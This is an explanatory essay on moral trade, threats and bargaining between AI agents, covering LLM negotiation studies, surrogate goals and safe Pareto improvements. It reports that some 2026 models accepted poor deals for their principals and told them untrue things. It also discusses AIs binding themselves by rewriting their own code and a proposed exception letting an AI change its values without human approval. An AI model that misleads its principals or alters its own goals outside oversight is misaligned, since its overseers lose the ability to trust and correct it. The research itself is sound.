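Agents that argue about values may drift in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) describes a debate between two agents that simulated members of different cultures and did not represent real people. The minority's agent gradually adopted the Western majority's view, which the paper attributes to the model's training data. A more structured negotiation led both agents to give the most weight to respect for sovereignty while keeping some of their other values.

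None of these studies tests moral trade between agents. Pelc's survey respondents considered a moral trade, but they had no agents and did not bargain. The closest skill researchers have measured is trading across several terms of an ordinary deal, which also depends on finding out who cares more about what.

The evidence on how well AI agents negotiate is mixed. GPT-5 negotiated very well in *PieArena*, while Cosentino and colleagues found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but often made concessions without asking for something valuable in return. In these games, researchers usually tell each agent exactly how much every outcome is worth. Moral trade adds a difficulty because few people could put such exact values on outcomes based on their moral views.

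### What carries over to much more capable agents

Newer models have generally found more of the joint gains, and Opus won better prices than Haiku, so much more capable agents would probably do better at both. Their loyalty is harder to predict. Models released in 2026 still accepted poor prices for their principals and told them things that weren't true, even though the models had no stake of their own in the games.

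The experiments also leave out what makes bargaining dangerous. If talks fail, each side only misses a gain. No agent can start a war or irrevocably commit to a demand, and Sadab and colleagues banned the agents asking for money from using threats or deception. So even perfect scores would be no evidence that AIs could avoid a commitment race.

The gap between Opus and Haiku may be more relevant to large bargains. Both were current models from the same company, but if Petra's AI were years ahead of Marta's, Marta could lose much more than a fifth of the price and still think the deal was fair. A shopper who makes hundreds of purchases may eventually notice that other people pay less, but the galaxies might be divided only once. Marta could insist that both sides use equally capable agents, though Petra would have little reason to agree unless Marta could otherwise refuse to bargain.

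## Threats and the value they can destroy

Refusing to bargain would protect Marta only if Petra couldn't respond by making her worse off. In most of the examples so far, a party could turn down an offer and keep what it had. A threat takes that option away. It is a commitment to make another party worse off unless that party gives something up, even though carrying it out brings no direct benefit.

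MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value at all. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

### Telling a threat from a trade

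Victoria and Paul were both better off for their deal than if they had never met. If either had refused, Paul would have kept eating meat and Victoria would have kept giving $100 a year, since refusing an ordinary trade leaves people where they started. Forethought adds that both parties to a trade can agree that the commitments behind it do no damage. A contract that stops Victoria from backing out hurts nobody, but Alice's commitment hurts animals whenever she has to honour it.

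Some demands sound like threats but aren't. A bank may warn that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an online post about game theory, points out that the bank repossesses for its own benefit, so it is only announcing what it would do anyway.

The case of Marta and Wen is harder. Marta planned to mine her distant galaxies for reserves, and Wen would pay her to leave them untouched. If Marta would have mined them even if nobody objected, her offer not to mine is a trade, and it leaves Wen better off than if the two had never met. But suppose Marta finds out how much Wen would pay and plans twice as many mines. The extra mines are worth nothing to her unless Wen pays to prevent them, so planning them is a threat, even though her offer sounds the same as before.

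To tell whether Marta's offer is a threat, it is better to ask what she would have done if nobody could have paid her to stop. Asking whether Wen would be better off if Marta had never existed doesn't help, because without her there would have been no mines, so even her honest offer would look like a threat. But Marta may be the only one who knows what she would have done. The reserves were worth a tiny fraction of a point to her, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether she was acting out of caution or greed.

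Alice could also threaten to withhold a benefit, such as rescuing animals she could easily save. Forethought is less worried about this because a threatener can usually get more leverage with the same resources by threatening a specific harm. But it notes that people today have far fewer legal remedies against threats to withhold a large benefit than against threats of harm.

### Why caring about others creates a target

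Alice's threat works only because Bob cares about animals. If he cared only about his own comfort, she would have to threaten him or his property, which he could guard. Since he cares about animals everywhere, she can threaten animals that she owns and he can't reach. Idris is even more vulnerable to threats, because he cares about every mind in every galaxy.

People with strong scruples could lose nearly everything this way, even if nobody carries out a threat. Suppose a group of altruists own 100 galaxies, and Petra can fill one of hers with suffering minds, which the altruists consider as bad as losing ten galaxies of happy minds. She demands nine galaxies to leave it empty. Giving up nine is the smaller loss, so they agree. The deal doesn't stop her from making the same demand again, and after 11 demands they have one galaxy left. No mind has suffered, but Petra's monuments now fill 99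 galaxies that would have held happy people.

The altruists would find it hard to make threats of their own. Forethought suggests that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others. Petra is also a poor target, since she cares only about her own monuments. Nash's rule would make things worse, because it rewards a party for finding new ways to hurt the other side if talks fail. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes rules that depend less on threats, but treats the problem as unsolved.

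A reader of Forethought's newsletter wondered whether blackmail would fade if there is a correct moral view and greater intelligence helped people judge how confident to be in their own moral views. Forethought replied that blackmail could persist, because many or most people might still not act on the correct view.

The ability to pool resources for shared goods can also make a group easier to threaten. Suppose each of a million galaxy owners thinks that a galaxy of tortured minds would be as bad as losing a thousandth of their own galaxy. If they can't coordinate, each would give up at most that thousandth and would rather let the others give instead, so a threatener can expect very little. If they can coordinate, they would together give up as many as 1,000 galaxies. Forethought doubts that coordination would leave such a group worse off overall, because it also brings large gains. But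 it might be bad for people who care mostly about preventing bad things, since they run the same risk of threats and benefit less.

### How a small share of threats can outweigh everything else

If someone does carry out a threat, the harm may be much larger than the resources behind it would suggest. Suppose a fraction *f* of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does *k* times as much harm as a unit put to its best use does good. If all other resources go to their best use, the value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is

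(1 − *f*) − *f* × *k*

If *f* is 1 per cent and *k* is 1, the future keeps 98 per cent of its value. If *k* is 100, the total is slightly below zero, so a future with no one in it would have been better. The next table gives the values of *k* above which the future is no longer mostly great, and those above which it is worse than an empty one.

| Share of resources spent carrying out threats | No longer mostly great if *k* is above | Worse than nothing if *k* is above |
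|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 499 | 999 |
| 1% | 49 | 99 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 25% | 1 | 3 |

Two separate effects could make *k* large. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would compensate for them. These effects multiply, so if suffering matters ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness, and the same resources can produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, *k* is 100.

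The formula optimistically assumes that people use everything else perfectly. MacAskill's range for the future as a whole goes up to only a tenth of the possible value. If people got that fraction from the other 99 per cent, the total would turn negative once *k* passed about 10.

### What threats do to different moral views

The formula treats value as linear. On bounded views, which limit the value that good things can add, the effect of threats depends on whether people subtract bads from goods before or after applying the limit.

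Suppose *x* units of good have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches but never reaches 1. A civilisation produces 99 units of good, and someone carries out a threat that produces 1 unit of bad. If we subtract the bad from the good first, 98 units remain and the future is worth about 0.99. The threat makes almost no difference because the value of the good is already so close to its limit. If we instead apply the formula to good and bad separately, the good is worth 0.99 and the bad is worth minus 0.5, so the future is worth 0.49. The loss is large because the first unit of bad does half of all the damage that bad could ever do.

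Forethought finds it more natural to count goods and bads separately, and thinks it implausible that there is any meaningful limit to how bad things can get. It seems that any terrible future could be made twice as bad by making it bigger. On such a view, no amount of good can make up for enough suffering.

The table shows what Forethought concludes if threateners use a small but meaningful share of all resources to carry out their threats.

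| Limit on good | Goods and bads | Weight of bads | Mostly-great future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Summed together | Not much heavier than goods | Likely |
| Bounded | Summed together | Much heavier | Unlikely |
| Bounded | Summed separately | Bounded, with a limit at least as large as for goods | Unlikely, and worth zero at best |
| Bounded | Summed separately | No limit, or a far larger one than for goods | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
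| Unbounded | Either way | Not much heavier than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other people's values combine easily with the correct view |
| Unbounded | Either way | Much heavier | Unlikely |

Forethought expects that if no threats are carried out, only linear views will fall short. This seems optimistic for views that sum goods and bads separately, because on those views one star's worth of cruelty can do as much damage as a carried-out threat. People who hold such views could pay others to stop most careless or incidental cruelty, but they would find it harder to pay off anyone who wants cruelty for its own sake.

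Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent carried-out threats, even if that means giving up a lot, because nobody knows which view is correct and most of these views are sensitive to such threats.

### Whether capable agents would carry out threats

It is much less clear how often such threats would happen. Forethought writes that there is very little public work on the subject. One reason is that researchers are reluctant to publish, because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the question in any depth, so the small but meaningful share in their table is an assumption. More work has appeared since their August 2025 essay, including *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tests a way of directing threats at something an agent's principal doesn't care about.

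There is good reason to expect that few threats will be carried out. Alice has no wish to hurt animals, and she would lose something by doing so. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) compares carrying out a threat to going to war, because the threatener loses too and may face retaliation or legal action, so both sides would have preferred to avoid it.

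Suppose Alice threatens to hurt the animals unless Bob gives her 10 galaxies. She would lose the equivalent of 1 galaxy by carrying out the threat, and Bob would consider it as bad as losing 20. If he always gives in, she gains 10 each time, but if she knows he never will, she can only lose by threatening him. The online essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a target publicly announce that she will never give in, so that giving in would damage her credibility. It cites the US government, which has such a policy, as an example.

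According to the post on giving in to threats, Bob can do better by sometimes giving in, just as Idris's AI sometimes accepted a greedy demand. If he gives in with probability *p*, Alice expects to gain 10*p* and lose 1 − *p*, so threatening him doesn't benefit her as long as *p* is below 1 in 11. In the post's example of two drivers heading for a collision, the target can give in 97 per cent of the time, because a crash would be as terrible for the other driver as for him. Alice loses very little by hurting animals, so Bob would have to refuse more than ten times out of eleven, which is hardly better than always refusing.

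Such a policy is easy to adopt in advance but much harder to stick to. Once Alice has irrevocably committed herself, Bob loses 20 if he refuses and 10 if he pays. Under causal decision theory, he should pay. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he should choose as if he were deciding what his decision procedure outputs, including in Alice's predictions of him. If that procedure leads him to refuse, Alice would probably have foreseen this and not threatened him. So he should refuse, even though she has already committed herself.

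*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a case that shows how much harm this reasoning can do. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right box costs a little money. An almost perfect predictor has put a bomb in the left box if it expected this person to take the right one. They can see a bomb in the left box. Under functional decision theory, they should still take it, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb there. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and thinks their account is wrong.

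Bob may not have to settle this dispute. Even a follower of causal decision theory has a reason to bind his AI in advance to refuse threats, since this will deter some threateners. But Alice can also bind herself early, which leads to a commitment race.

Another comment under the post on giving in to threats argues that this leaves threateners and targets in the same position, since each wants a policy that ignores what the other does. Targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, but other differences might favour the threateners.

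With the numbers above, always refusing is better for Bob than always giving in if it deters more than half of the people who would otherwise threaten him. Each one who goes ahead anyway does him 20 galaxies' worth of harm, when he could have handed over 10.

Alice might also disguise her threat as something that no policy could deter. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolls into the road, since the driver's policy doesn't affect whether boulders fall. Alice could try to make her threat look similar by building a machine that hurts animals unless someone pays her, and then giving up control of it. The post's author would swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody created to get a concession. To follow this policy, Bob would have to know where the machine came from.

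### Mistakes and malice

Threats can also fail because someone guesses wrong. Alice will find it worth threatening Bob if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that he will pay. Even if she is right to take that chance, he may refuse. If she has bound herself to carry out the threat, the animals then suffer.

Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that better ways of making commitments could encourage people to make more threats, and so increase the total harm. For example, threateners who can't bind themselves might make 10 threats, be refused every time, and carry out only 1. If they could bind themselves, they might make 100 threats, get what they demand in 95 cases, and carry out the other 5.

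*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the present-day example of ransomware. Criminals can extort money more easily if they can credibly promise to restore the victim's data. Such commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent.

Some agents might not mind carrying out their threats. If Alice is spiteful, Bob's distress makes up for part of what she loses by carrying out hers. Clifton thinks AI systems could become spiteful in training if developers select those that do best relative to their opponents, since hurting an opponent would then be as useful as doing well. The less Alice loses by hurting the animals, the less often Bob can give in without making her threats worthwhile. If she loses nothing, his refusal no longer gives her a reason to stop.

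If Alice enjoys cruelty so much that she would hurt the animals anyway, she isn't making a threat by the definition above. Bob could pay her to stop, just as Wen could pay Marta. But an AI might be able to change its own wants, so Bob would also have to find out whether Alice had acquired her taste for cruelty so that he would pay her to stop.

### Whether the law could forbid threats

Most legal systems punish threats of violence and have rules about contracts signed under duress. But as Forethought points out, legal definitions of blackmail usually depend on harm to the victim, and Alice isn't threatening to harm Bob or his property. If the law lets her treat her own animals badly, she can probably threaten to do it. Forethought takes the lack of laws against such threats as a sign that it may be very hard to draw the line objectively. In Marta's case, a court would have to work out how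 many mines she would have planned if Wen had been unwilling to pay.

Lawmakers could avoid this question by banning the harm itself, as Marta wanted to do with cruelty. That works for harms nearly everyone recognises. But Wen objects to mines, and someone else might object to shrines to other gods. A government that banned everything a threatener could use against somebody would leave people free to do very little.

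The law could also make threats less believable. Clifton notes that the law typically doesn't let a threatener ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Courts could likewise refuse to enforce any contract that commits someone to cause harm. But these legal limits would have no effect on an AI that could bind itself by changing its own code.

A law against threats would itself rely on something that looks like a threat, because the state spends money on imprisoning people partly to deter others. The post on giving in to threats argues that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents, because they would refuse to give in. One reader replies that the state would still have good reason to punish them as an example to everyone else. If the post is right, the law would have to physically stop people from carrying out threats.

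Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Petra took 99 galaxies from the altruists by threatening them, so she would want compensation for giving up the power to make threats. Both sides might still gain from a ban if some of her threats would otherwise have led to real harm. But the altruists would be compensating her for safety they would have had anyway if she had never learned what they cared about. And if she later became stronger than whoever enforced the ban, she could start making threats again.

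## Surrogate goals and other ways to make threats less harmful

If the law can't reliably stop threats, people may still be able to limit the damage when someone carries one out. One proposal is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that its principal doesn't share, so that threateners target that goal instead of what the principal cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* explains the idea with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told the AI agent that makes his decisions to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money and expect the same response. If the agent refuses and she burns it, she loses $100 without harming Bob.

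As an invented example, suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000 in sales, leaving the market would cost him $400, and Alice would gain $200 if he left. His agent can't tell how serious she is and gives in 60 per cent of the time. She carries out the threat whenever it refuses.

| | Alice threatens adverts | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss if his agent gives in | $400 | $400 |
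| Bob's loss if his agent refuses | $1,000 | $0 |
| Bob's expected loss | $640 | $240 |
| Alice's expected gain | $80 | $80 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, so she might still choose the adverts. Bob can make the threat to burn money more profitable for her by making his agent care slightly more about the burned money. If the agent gives in to that threat 61 per cent of the time, Alice expects $83 from making it, and Bob's expected loss rises only to $244. He could instead make the agent less willing to give in to threats of adverts, but this could backfire if Alice had never heard of surrogate goals and threatened the adverts anyway.

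Bob still expects to lose $240, because a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion. It would not have helped the altruists who gave Petra 99 galaxies, since she never had to carry out a threat. A surrogate goal helps when a target refuses. In the example where carried-out threats used 1 per cent of all resources and cancelled out the value of everything else, surrogate goals would have cut the loss to that 1 per cent.

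Bob's agent has to keep treating the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it reasoned that burned money does Bob no harm and always refused, Alice would go back to the adverts.

### Choosing the extra goal

Baumann gave an early account of the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). His example is an agent that cares strongly about preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the agent wouldn't waste effort preventing them in ordinary life. It could also be made to care only about spheres that someone creates to carry out a threat, but it would then have to tell threats apart from honest offers, which is hard.

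The extra goal should be unrelated to the original one. If an agent that wanted to protect its principal's life adopted the goal of preventing murder, a single death threat would put both goals at risk. It also helps if the agent cares more about bigger violations of the extra goal. A threatener who wanted to raise the stakes could then threaten a bigger sphere, and would have less reason to add a death threat.

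Threateners act on what they believe an agent wants, so the agent has to convince them that it has the surrogate goal. Once it cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to keep this secret, since the news would invite threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Baumann's later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, raises a second problem. We often learn what others care about by watching what they do, but a well-chosen surrogate goal leaves an agent's everyday behaviour unchanged. An agent could spend some resources on the goal to show that it is sincere, or its developers could make its goals visible to everyone.

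Alice may also know things that Bob doesn't. Suppose she owns a billboard company and can run the adverts for $60. Threatening adverts now gives her an expected $96, compared with $80 for threatening to burn $100. For her to prefer the threat to burn money, Bob's agent would have to give in to it about 66 per cent of the time, which would raise his expected loss to $264. That is still far below $640, but Bob doesn't know her costs, so he would have to guess how often to give in. If he guesses too low, she threatens the adverts, and if he guesses too high, he gives in more often than he needs to.

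Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made them more profitable, it would attract threats. If it made them less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting it, and would aim the punishment at what those people originally cared about.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when many people care about the same thing. Suppose a thousand people want to protect the same animals, and each gives their AI a different surrogate goal. A threat against the animals puts pressure on all thousand AIs, while a threat against one surrogate goal affects only one, so a threatener may prefer to threaten the animals. They could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but each might then be tempted to choose a rarer one that attracted fewer threats. Baumann leaves this problem open.

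He also describes a bolder version, in which the agent tries to prevent something its principal would like. Idris's AI, for example, might be averse to galaxies of blissful minds, but only if someone created them to carry out a threat. If Petra carried out such a threat, she would give Idris something he wanted. Baumann thinks this version would be especially easy to get wrong.

### Improvements that work however the parties bargain

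Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer present the general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

In their main example, the Demand Game, two countries find oil in the desert between them. Each appoints a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. Each country can send an army or only its leader, and an armed country will invade an unarmed one, so by default both send armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

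The countries could instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home. If both commissions then demand the desert, no war follows. But if the commissions knew this, they might demand the desert more readily, so the countries also tell them to treat that harmless clash as if it were a war. The payoffs below are invented.

| What the commissions choose | Result with armies | Result without armies | How the unarmed commissions score it |
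|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −50 each | 10 each | −50 each |
| One demands it, the other yields | 20 and 0 | 20 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Both yield | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |

The unarmed commissions face the same scores as the armed ones, so they should make the same choices. Nobody has to know what those choices will be. Whenever the armed commissions would have started a war, each country now gets 10 instead of −50, and in every other case nothing changes.

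To state the definition formally, let *G* be the original game and *G*′ the changed game that the principals tell their representatives to play. Π(*G*) is the outcome when the representatives play *G*, and *u* is a principal's payoff, measured by that principal's original values. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every principal,

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty

An ordinary Pareto improvement might make everyone better off only on average, and the parties would have to agree on the odds. This definition requires that nobody end up worse off in any possible case.

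The result for the Demand Game depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never pick an option that is worse for them than another option whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect how they choose among the rest. Second, if two games have the same structure, they play both the same way. The second assumption would fail if a commission feared a score of −50 on paper less than a real war.

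Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other gives the same one, because otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. The countries could make their instructions conditional by using programs that read each other's code, as in open-source game theory.

Sometimes one party can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose which of two projects to work on while sharing a resource. The first robot manages the resource and controls access tightly, because the second would always gain by stealing. This slows both down. If the second robot's owner commits it not to steal, the controls become unnecessary. But the commitment would also change what the second robot stands to gain from each project, and the first robot's owner might fear that it would now push harder for its favourite. So the second robot's owner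 also tells it to score each project as if the theft and the controls were still there.

These methods don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. The two countries can disagree completely about who deserves the oil, and Bob doesn't have to decide whether Alice's demand is reasonable. He also doesn't have to estimate what she could get by threatening him, as he would if he wanted to buy her off with a fixed sum. By contrast, Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can help Idris and Petra only if they both accept the same formula for dividing galaxies.

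Improvements of this kind can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can invent new options for their representatives and attach any achievable result to each.

### Simulated wars and renegotiation

Parties who expect to fight can also agree to replace the fight with something less harmful that has the same winner. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, mention a lottery over a disputed territory in which each side's chance equals its chance of winning the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could bargain as they normally would and, if the talks failed, honour the result of a simulated war. It mentions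 single combat as a historical precedent but thinks there are important differences.

The three researchers build such arrangements out of renegotiation programs. Each party submits a program that contains its ordinary way of bargaining and a proposal for what to do if that goes badly. The programs read each other and compute the result of ordinary bargaining. If that result would be wasteful and both proposals name the same better outcome, they choose that outcome. Otherwise, they bargain in the ordinary way. A renegotiation program also does this if the other party hasn't submitted one.

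The Center gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half of the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both still make these demands, but when the demands clash, each falls back on trying to take over without the device, so the conflict doesn't destroy the world.

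DiGiovanni and colleagues use a milder case, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each principal has a favourite time, which is worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. If each assistant expects the other to back down, both insist on their own principal's favourite and nobody meets. If both assistants name the third time as their fallback, each principal gets 1 instead.

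They then ask whether self-interested parties would choose such programs, even if each has its own beliefs about what the other will do. They prove that each party does at least as well by making its program willing to renegotiate, if the party is certain the other side won't punish it for this. But the parties might still propose different fallbacks, which would leave them with the original clash.

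To deal with this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under similar assumptions, each party will want to use a program that protects a minimum, which is the least that party could get among the outcomes where no party could do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1.

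For the AIs that could each lock in a demand for 60 of 100 galaxies, the minimum is the 40 that an AI gets by giving way. If both lock in, they can fall back on 40 each instead of fighting. Idris loses nothing by offering Petra this fallback, because she would have got 40 by giving way to him.

### Why a party might refuse

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if they make the same demands as before. But people may demand more when conflict is less harmful, just as insured drivers may take more risks. Suppose each AI thinks there is an even chance that the other has locked in a demand for 60 galaxies. Without a fallback, locking in gives an expected 40 galaxies and staying flexible gives 45, so both stay flexible and get 50 each. A fallback of 40 makes conflict less dangerous, so locking in now gives an expected 50, while staying flexible still gives 45. Both lock in and end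 up with 40 each.

A party that foresees this may join only if joining won't lead the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate conditions. Under the first, the other side must make the same demand whether or not the party joins. Under the second, it must make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the party would refuse. For example, the other side might demand 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the party joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known the party would refuse. It then meets the first condition but not the second. The Center hasn't settled which condition agents would insist on.

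A surrogate goal may help here if an agent adopts it before making any demands. Bob's agent then cares about burned money, so it has as much reason to avoid provoking Alice as it had before. If Bob sets the agent's demands first and adds the goal afterwards, he can be reckless, because he knows that he won't be hurt if Alice carries out her threat. The Center therefore thinks the timing of AI systems' adoption of surrogate goals could matter a great deal.

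The order in which parties commit could also matter. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all parties choose their programs independently, but in practice one party might announce a commitment early to influence the others. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but it still needs to check the details.

The assumption about punishment can also be challenged. One defence is that if Idris offers a fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of the offer, Petra would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But Petra's program might ignore such conditions, in case they let Idris exploit her, and respond only to whether his program renegotiates at all. The more elaborate program in the 2024 paper also offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressive. The Center thinks it can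 fix this by attaching conditions to the offer. All of this requires each side to check what the other's program would have done in other circumstances, which AIs can't be sure of doing.

Parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If Idris and Petra's war would leave her with 50 galaxies, him with 20 and 30 in ruins, a simulated war saves the 30 but doesn't settle who gets them. They might insist on different splits and fight after all. The guaranteed minimum doesn't help, because the least that either could get in an outcome that wastes nothing is zero, since the other could take all 100. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that in cases like these the parties may do no better than the minimum.

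Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the argument. Showing that one plan is sure to beat the usual plan doesn't show that it beats every other plan. Bob knows that a surrogate goal is better than leaving his agent as it was, but ordering the agent to refuse every threat might turn out better or worse than the surrogate goal, depending on how Alice responds. One possible reply is that Bob can first adopt the surrogate goal, which improves on whatever he would have done next, and then decide how firmly his agent should refuse. Another is to look for changes that improve on any plan the parties might have had, as DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to do.

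### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and his co-authors reported the first experiments in April 2026. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and people then checked and corrected. Each scenario has three versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in one version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in another. The third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

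The language model advised the target whether to give in. The researchers estimated how often it would advise giving in by asking it 20 times per scenario. They wanted it to advise giving in to the threat of burning money exactly as often as it originally did for the ordinary threat.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote long instructions telling the models which kinds of threat to take seriously. The results show whether a model can carry over a way of responding from one kind of threat to another, but not how models respond to threats without such instructions.

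The researchers compared four methods:

- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to follow one.
- In fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model further on examples of the desired responses, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- The three-step method used separate conversations. In one, the model decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat in another conversation, and then responded to the rewritten version in a third, where nothing mentioned surrogate goals.
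- The last method was the same, except that a model fine-tuned on 71 scenarios did the rewriting.

The researchers measured success by squaring the gap between the two rates of giving in for each scenario and averaging the squares. Chance variation in the answers makes this average too high. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to either threat, 20 answers to each would still produce an average squared gap of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error, so some of their figures came out slightly below zero. A corrected figure of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 points.

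Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did far worse. This order was the same across the models. The researchers also wanted the rest of a model's behaviour to stay the same, so they wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house full of cash.

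| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between responses to the two threats | Poor | Best | Close second |
| Response to ordinary threats | Changed | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Change when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5 points, or over 10 if the model couldn't reason first | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
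| Scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests | Fell for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The simple prompt's side effects differed between models. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. But GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and ambitions. With the three-step method, the models' opinions stayed the same. The researchers prefer that method overall because it has the fewest side effects. The side effects were similar when a fine-tuned model did the rewriting.

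The three-step method also addresses the worry that Bob's agent might stop taking Alice seriously once it knew that burned money was harmless, because the model that makes the decision sees only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, that model must respond as it would have before.

The results cover older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus), and the fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 dates from November 2023. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better, or they might be quicker to notice that a threat does no real harm. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 also cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model refused to rewrite so many of the threats.

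The experiments also left out the threatener, so no Alice had to decide whether she believed in the surrogate goal or whether to switch to threatening it. The target could only give in or refuse. A real business could also run its own adverts, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

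### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort. But it worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out by mistake, either by making crude commitments that can't be changed or by giving other parties a reason to refuse. A later post on its *Research* page adds that an agent might opt out of them to signal that it is aggressive.

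The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether they can reason accurately about these ideas. So far it has found that they mostly reason poorly about them, even with a lot of background material. It also wants to persuade AI companies to keep the option open when this takes little effort. It estimates that about two and a half full-time staff in total are working on all of this.

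The agenda gives an example of a sensible safety rule that could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check with a human. The AI would then have to judge whether anyone was left to ask, and whether the goal it wanted to add was really a surrogate.

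## Whether compromise needs moral agreement

Idris and Petra can follow Nash's rule, or replace a war with a lottery, even if each thinks the other's plans are worthless. So people can strike a bargain without sharing values, though they may still need to share something for the bargain to produce a good future.

People might share values (views about what makes a future good), a willingness to bargain by common rules such as keeping promises and making no threats, or a motivation to act on what they judge to be good. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, someone may sincerely believe they should give more to the poor but never do it, and someone with no interest in what is good may keep every contract they sign.

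People can agree on rules more easily than on values. A society that wants monuments and a society that wants blissful minds both get more of what they want if people don't steal and courts enforce contracts. Each could arrive at these rules without discussing ethics with the other.

### How much bargaining can do

If everyone had the same values and acted on them, they would have little to bargain over. They would still have to divide up the work, but nobody would free-ride, because nobody would have a private project to put the saved resources toward. They might all consider the result close to ideal. If their values were mistaken, though, the future could still be bad, and there would be no dissenters to trade for a few galaxies and use them for something better.

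| What the parties' values have in common | What bargaining can deliver | How well the future does on the correct view |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | A division of labour | Very well or very badly, depending on whether the parties are right |
| Something | Hybrid goods and shared funding, as well as division, exchange and peace | It depends on what the view's supporters own and what others will sell |
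| Nothing | Division, exchange and peace | No better than its supporters' own share allows, except by luck |

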